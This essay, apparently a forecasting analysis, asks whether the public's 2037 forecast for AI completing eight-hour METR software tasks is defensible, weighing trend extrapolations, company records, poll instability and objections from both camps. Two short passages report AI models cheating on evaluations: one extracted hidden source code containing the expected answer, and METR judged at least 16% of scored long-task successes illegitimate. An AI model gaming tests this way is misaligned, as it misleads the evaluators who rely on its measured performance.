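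Adding guides can widen a range that covers all of them but never narrow it, and a single extreme forecast can make almost any opinion acceptable. A guide should therefore count toward the range only if it answers the same question as the others and rests on some evidence of its own. Trimming the extremes also helps, but it can go too far. The middle half of expert answers excludes half the experts, so a member of the public who falls just outside it is no more clearly wrong than those experts are.

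## What a defensible lay view would say

The public's answer of 2037 for eight-hour software tasks is easier to score than most beliefs about AI. LEAP's question specified a test, a task length and a success rate, so the answer can be compared with a date extrapolated from a trend and a date from a panel of forecasters for the same event.

### The public's 2037

When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. It had to double about 2.4 times to reach eight hours (log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4). On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which left 1.4 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach eight hours at METR's long-run, recent and latest doubling times.

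| Doubling time | Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20 | Starting from 3.1 hours on May 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | August 2027 | End of January 2027 |
| 131 days | March 2027 | November 2026 |
| 3.6 months | January 2027 | October 2026 |

The public's median of 2037 is about ten years later than these dates, and well after the superforecasters' 2028 and the experts' 2030. A researcher can conclude that 2037 is probably much too late without choosing between these standards. Interest rates, share prices and GDP don't imply a date for this event.

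Errors in the measurements are too small to change that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours for the Mythos model. At 131 days per doubling, the low end puts the milestone in March 2027 and the high end in June 2026. Barry's note for METR found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, which would bring the milestone forward by up to 131 days.

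Two of the dates in the last column have already passed, but AI had probably not reached the milestone by late November. On October 6, the highest 80% horizon in METR's data file was 3.1 hours, though the file included no newer frontier models. One of those models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success, but considered neither figure robust.

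In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on their new, harder tasks, somewhat less than the working week reported in headlines. According to Metavert, recent models' 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons, which suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 2.7 to 6.8 hours for these models. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in about one to six months.

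Records of real work inside AI companies can give later dates. OpenAI's agents finished 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in March and 35% in October. If the log-odds of success keep rising at that rate, the agents will reach 80% in September 2027. OpenAI's success rates also imply that the agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 16 minutes in October. If that horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon did from March to October, it will reach eight hours in late 2028. If it keeps growing at its own much slower rate, it will get there in 2034.

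The 2034 date is the least reliable of the three, because the 16-minute figure comes from extending a curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. It is also the only one close to the public's answer, so someone thinking of ordinary office work might have had a reason to say something like 2034. But LEAP asked about METR's tests.

### The same people, a different question

The public did much better on the question about the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. Its median was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The half-hour gap between the public and superforecasters is about a fifth of a doubling. All three medians will probably turn out too low, because METR had judged that AI companies' unreleased models were likely to be at 3 to 4 hours by mid-March, a month before the survey opened.

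Each group's two medians together imply how fast it expected the horizon to grow. In the table, a year such as 2037 means the middle of that year.

| Group | Doubling time, April to December 2026 | Doubling time from then to eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7 months | 15 months |
| Experts | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| Public | 8 months | 7.4 years |

All three groups expected progress to slow down after 2026, but the public expected it to almost stop. An assumption of linear growth can't explain the public's forecast, because if the horizon kept growing by 1.5 hours every eight months or so, as the public expected for 2026, it would still reach eight hours in the spring of 2029.

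The two questions also require different reasoning. Anyone who knows that the current figure is 1.5 hours can guess that it will double by December. To name the year it will reach eight hours, they have to think about how growth compounds or rely on a general feeling that such things are a decade away. The median answers may also come from different people, so few individuals may have given both.

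The public did almost as well as the superforecasters on 2026 but was ten years behind the trend on eight-hour tasks, so a survey that asked about only one of these would give an incomplete picture of what the public thinks about AI progress.

### Six meanings of "overhyped"

The opinion that AI is overhyped combines several claims, which need different standards.

| Claim | Fitting standard | Verdict, December 2026 |
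|---|---|---|
| AI can do hardly any work that people pay professionals for | Tests on real paid projects | Contradicted |
| AI can't do a day's work without someone checking it | Companies' records and trials on real work | Supported |
| AI has stopped improving | The ECI and time horizons | Contradicted |
| AI has had little effect on the economy so far | Output, productivity and employment figures | Supported |
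| AI will have little effect on the economy by the 2040s | None yet | Open |
| AI companies promise more than they deliver | Their settled predictions | Supported on dates, open on substance |

The best AI agent did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It is therefore correct to say that AI currently can't do most such projects, but wrong to say that it can do hardly any.

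The evidence on reliability is less favorable to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Models also sometimes pass tests by cheating. In a report on early 2026, METR reviewed runs that its scoring had marked as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. That rate is high enough to justify checking AI's work on long tasks even when it appears to have succeeded.

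People are right to distrust the dates in company promises, since most events have taken longer than company leaders predicted. We don't yet know whether the larger promises, such as AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything, will come true at all.

Poll results can be hard to match with these claims. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27% thought the speed of AI development was about right and only 8% thought it was too slow. People who call development too fast are unlikely to believe it has stopped, so the 64% suggests that few Americans think progress has stalled. But the question mainly measures what speed people want. Someone who expects AI to do eight-hour tasks in 2027 and someone who expects this in 2037 could both answer "too fast", and neither answer could be wrong in the way a forecast can. About three-quarters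 of Democrats gave this answer, compared with about half of Republicans, which may reflect their views on regulation more than their estimates of AI progress.

The public's median forecast of economic growth for 2025–29 is almost the same as the economists', so the public doesn't seem to expect too much or too little. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it may take jobs. People who fear that AI will take their jobs probably think it can do some useful work.

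Pollsters could test the claims about ability and reliability more directly, for example by asking, "Out of 100 freelance projects, how many can the best AI do at least as well as a professional?" The answer in November was 41, so a respondent who said 10 would be off by 31.

### Answers that change on re-asking

Any verdict on "the public" also assumes that people would give the same answer if asked again, and many wouldn't. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with similar questions in between. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin each time.

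The design depends on respondents forgetting the first question, because otherwise they could repeat their earlier answer. In an earlier study with the same setup, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Such instability isn't new, and a voting study from 1948 put it between 11% and 33%. Better wording hardly helps. In four experiments, Jenke and King compared older questions with improved versions and found no statistically significant differences in instability. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions rather than to a lack of real opinions.

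A simple model shows what this could do to a poll. Suppose everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer with probability e each time. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If that is 23%, e is about 13%, and the poll will show

0.133 + 0.735 × true share

Random answers pull results toward 50%. A true majority of 69% would appear as 64%, and a view that only 2% of people hold would appear as 15%. Random answers therefore rarely turn a large majority into a minority, but they can make a fringe opinion look fairly common.

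They also shrink the gaps between groups. In LEAP's spring survey, 42.0% of the public and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, a gap of about 16 points. If both groups were as unstable as the people in these experiments, the true gap would be about 21 points. (This is only an illustration, since LEAP offered more than two options and its participants were probably more careful than most.)

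Unstable answers are more of a problem for dates, because careless errors skew late. A person who would say 2029 on reflection might carelessly say 2050, but an equally large error in the other direction would give 2008, which has already passed. Suppose 30% of respondents give a late date without much thought. The reported median is then the date by which 71% of the more careful respondents expect the event, rather than 50%. This could explain some of the gap between 2037 and the experts' 2030, though nobody has measured how much.

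A researcher can therefore still conclude that the public's median estimate for eight-hour tasks is too late. It would be much harder to defend a conclusion about one respondent, who might answer differently ten minutes later, or about a shift of two or three points between polls. Asking each person the question twice would take little time and show how much of a result is noise.

### A model lay view

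Someone without time to follow AI closely could reasonably hold the following view in December 2026. The probabilities are rough judgments, and changing any of them by ten percentage points would be equally defensible.

1. *AI can already do many well-defined computer tasks that would take a skilled person a day, but it fails too often for anyone to rely on the results unchecked.* METR's tests support the first half and Hong's trial supports the second. The second half should change once employers find that they can use AI's work as it comes, in trials they design themselves.

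2. *There is about an 80% chance that METR will report an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours by the end of 2027.* Even the slowest rate in the table above points to August 2027. The remaining 20% allows for a slowdown and for METR changing its tests or publishing late. If the best figure is still below five hours next summer, the chance should fall to about half.

3. *There is about an even chance that by 2030 the agents AI companies use themselves will finish four out of five day-long tasks without help.* The dates from OpenAI's records run from 2027 to 2034, and the late one is the weakest. If the agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks passes 70% by the end of 2027, an earlier date would be reasonable. If it is still below 50%, a later one would be.

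4. *There is only about a 10% chance that the US economy will grow by an average of more than 4% a year from 2027 to 2031.* Economists' median forecast is close to 2.5%, and it rises only to 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. Two years in a row with productivity growth above 3% would be a good reason to raise the estimate.

5. *When an AI company names a date for a major advance, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will arrive on time, and a good chance that it will arrive later.* The record behind this is very short, so each new result should count for a lot. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 will be due at the end of next year.

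6. *There is perhaps a 40% chance that by 2040 AI will do nearly all non-physical work at least as well as a good professional, though 20% or 80% would also be reasonable.* LEAP's experts imply about 20% by 2039. A higher figure makes sense because they have been raising their estimates of AI's impact and because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do. This estimate should move with AI's progress on work that no program can check, such as choosing what to research.

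The second estimate is much firmer than the sixth. It concerns a quantity that METR already measures and that needs to double only once or twice more, while the sixth depends on 14 years of progress in skills that researchers can barely measure. A person who felt equally sure of both would be making a mistake, even if both came true.

### Objections from people who expect fast change

Many people who work on AI would find this view too cautious. They can point to forecasters who tried to be moderate and were wrong. In January, Cotra set her forecast for the end of 2026 somewhat above the long-run trend, but by March 5 it felt "much too conservative" to her (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

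Their best argument is that the rate of progress is itself increasing. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Going from 135 days to 110 over roughly three doublings means that each doubling took about 7% less time than the one before. If that continued, all future doublings together would take

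3.6 / 0.07 ≈ 51 months

and the horizon would become infinite in early 2031, when AI could do any task of this kind that a person can. There is also a possible cause, since AI may be speeding up research at Anthropic. On this argument, 40% by 2040 is far too low.

The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If each doubling were 3% shorter than the last, the same formula would give ten years instead of four. The 110-day figure also comes from a different set of tasks than the earlier figures, so the change of test may explain part of the apparent acceleration. METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence about the cause.

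A similar argument also failed recently. ryan_greenblatt had seen "reasonably compelling" reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, which came out that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but by much less than the argument suggested. The acceleration is a good reason to say 60% or 70% by 2040 instead of 40%, but it doesn't make 40% unreasonable.

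### Objections from people who expect slow change

Skeptics can accept all of METR's published numbers and still think the model view gives them too much weight. METR says that its tasks resemble work a new hire or outside contractor could do without knowing the project, and that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. AI agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of having a program score it. The second prediction could therefore come true in 2027 without making much difference to most employers.

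The gap between how models perform on tests and on real work is already large, and Naam found that it was growing. Skeptics can also argue that it might persist because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work that no program can check. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. If judgment improves much more slowly than coding, 2030 is too early for the third prediction and 40% is too high for the sixth.

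This argument is stronger on what AI can do now than on how fast it is improving. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate for their own purposes, not to suit a test. Even so, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished without help more than doubled in seven months. Some of that rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, but they would have had to become much more selective to explain all of it. Over the past year, METR has also given higher ratings to evaluations designed by AI.

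A skeptic could reasonably answer 2034 instead of 2030 for day-long tasks at AI companies and 20% instead of 40% for 2040. But none of these arguments supports 2037 as the date for METR's test, because skeptics' main complaint is that AI does much better on such tests than at work.
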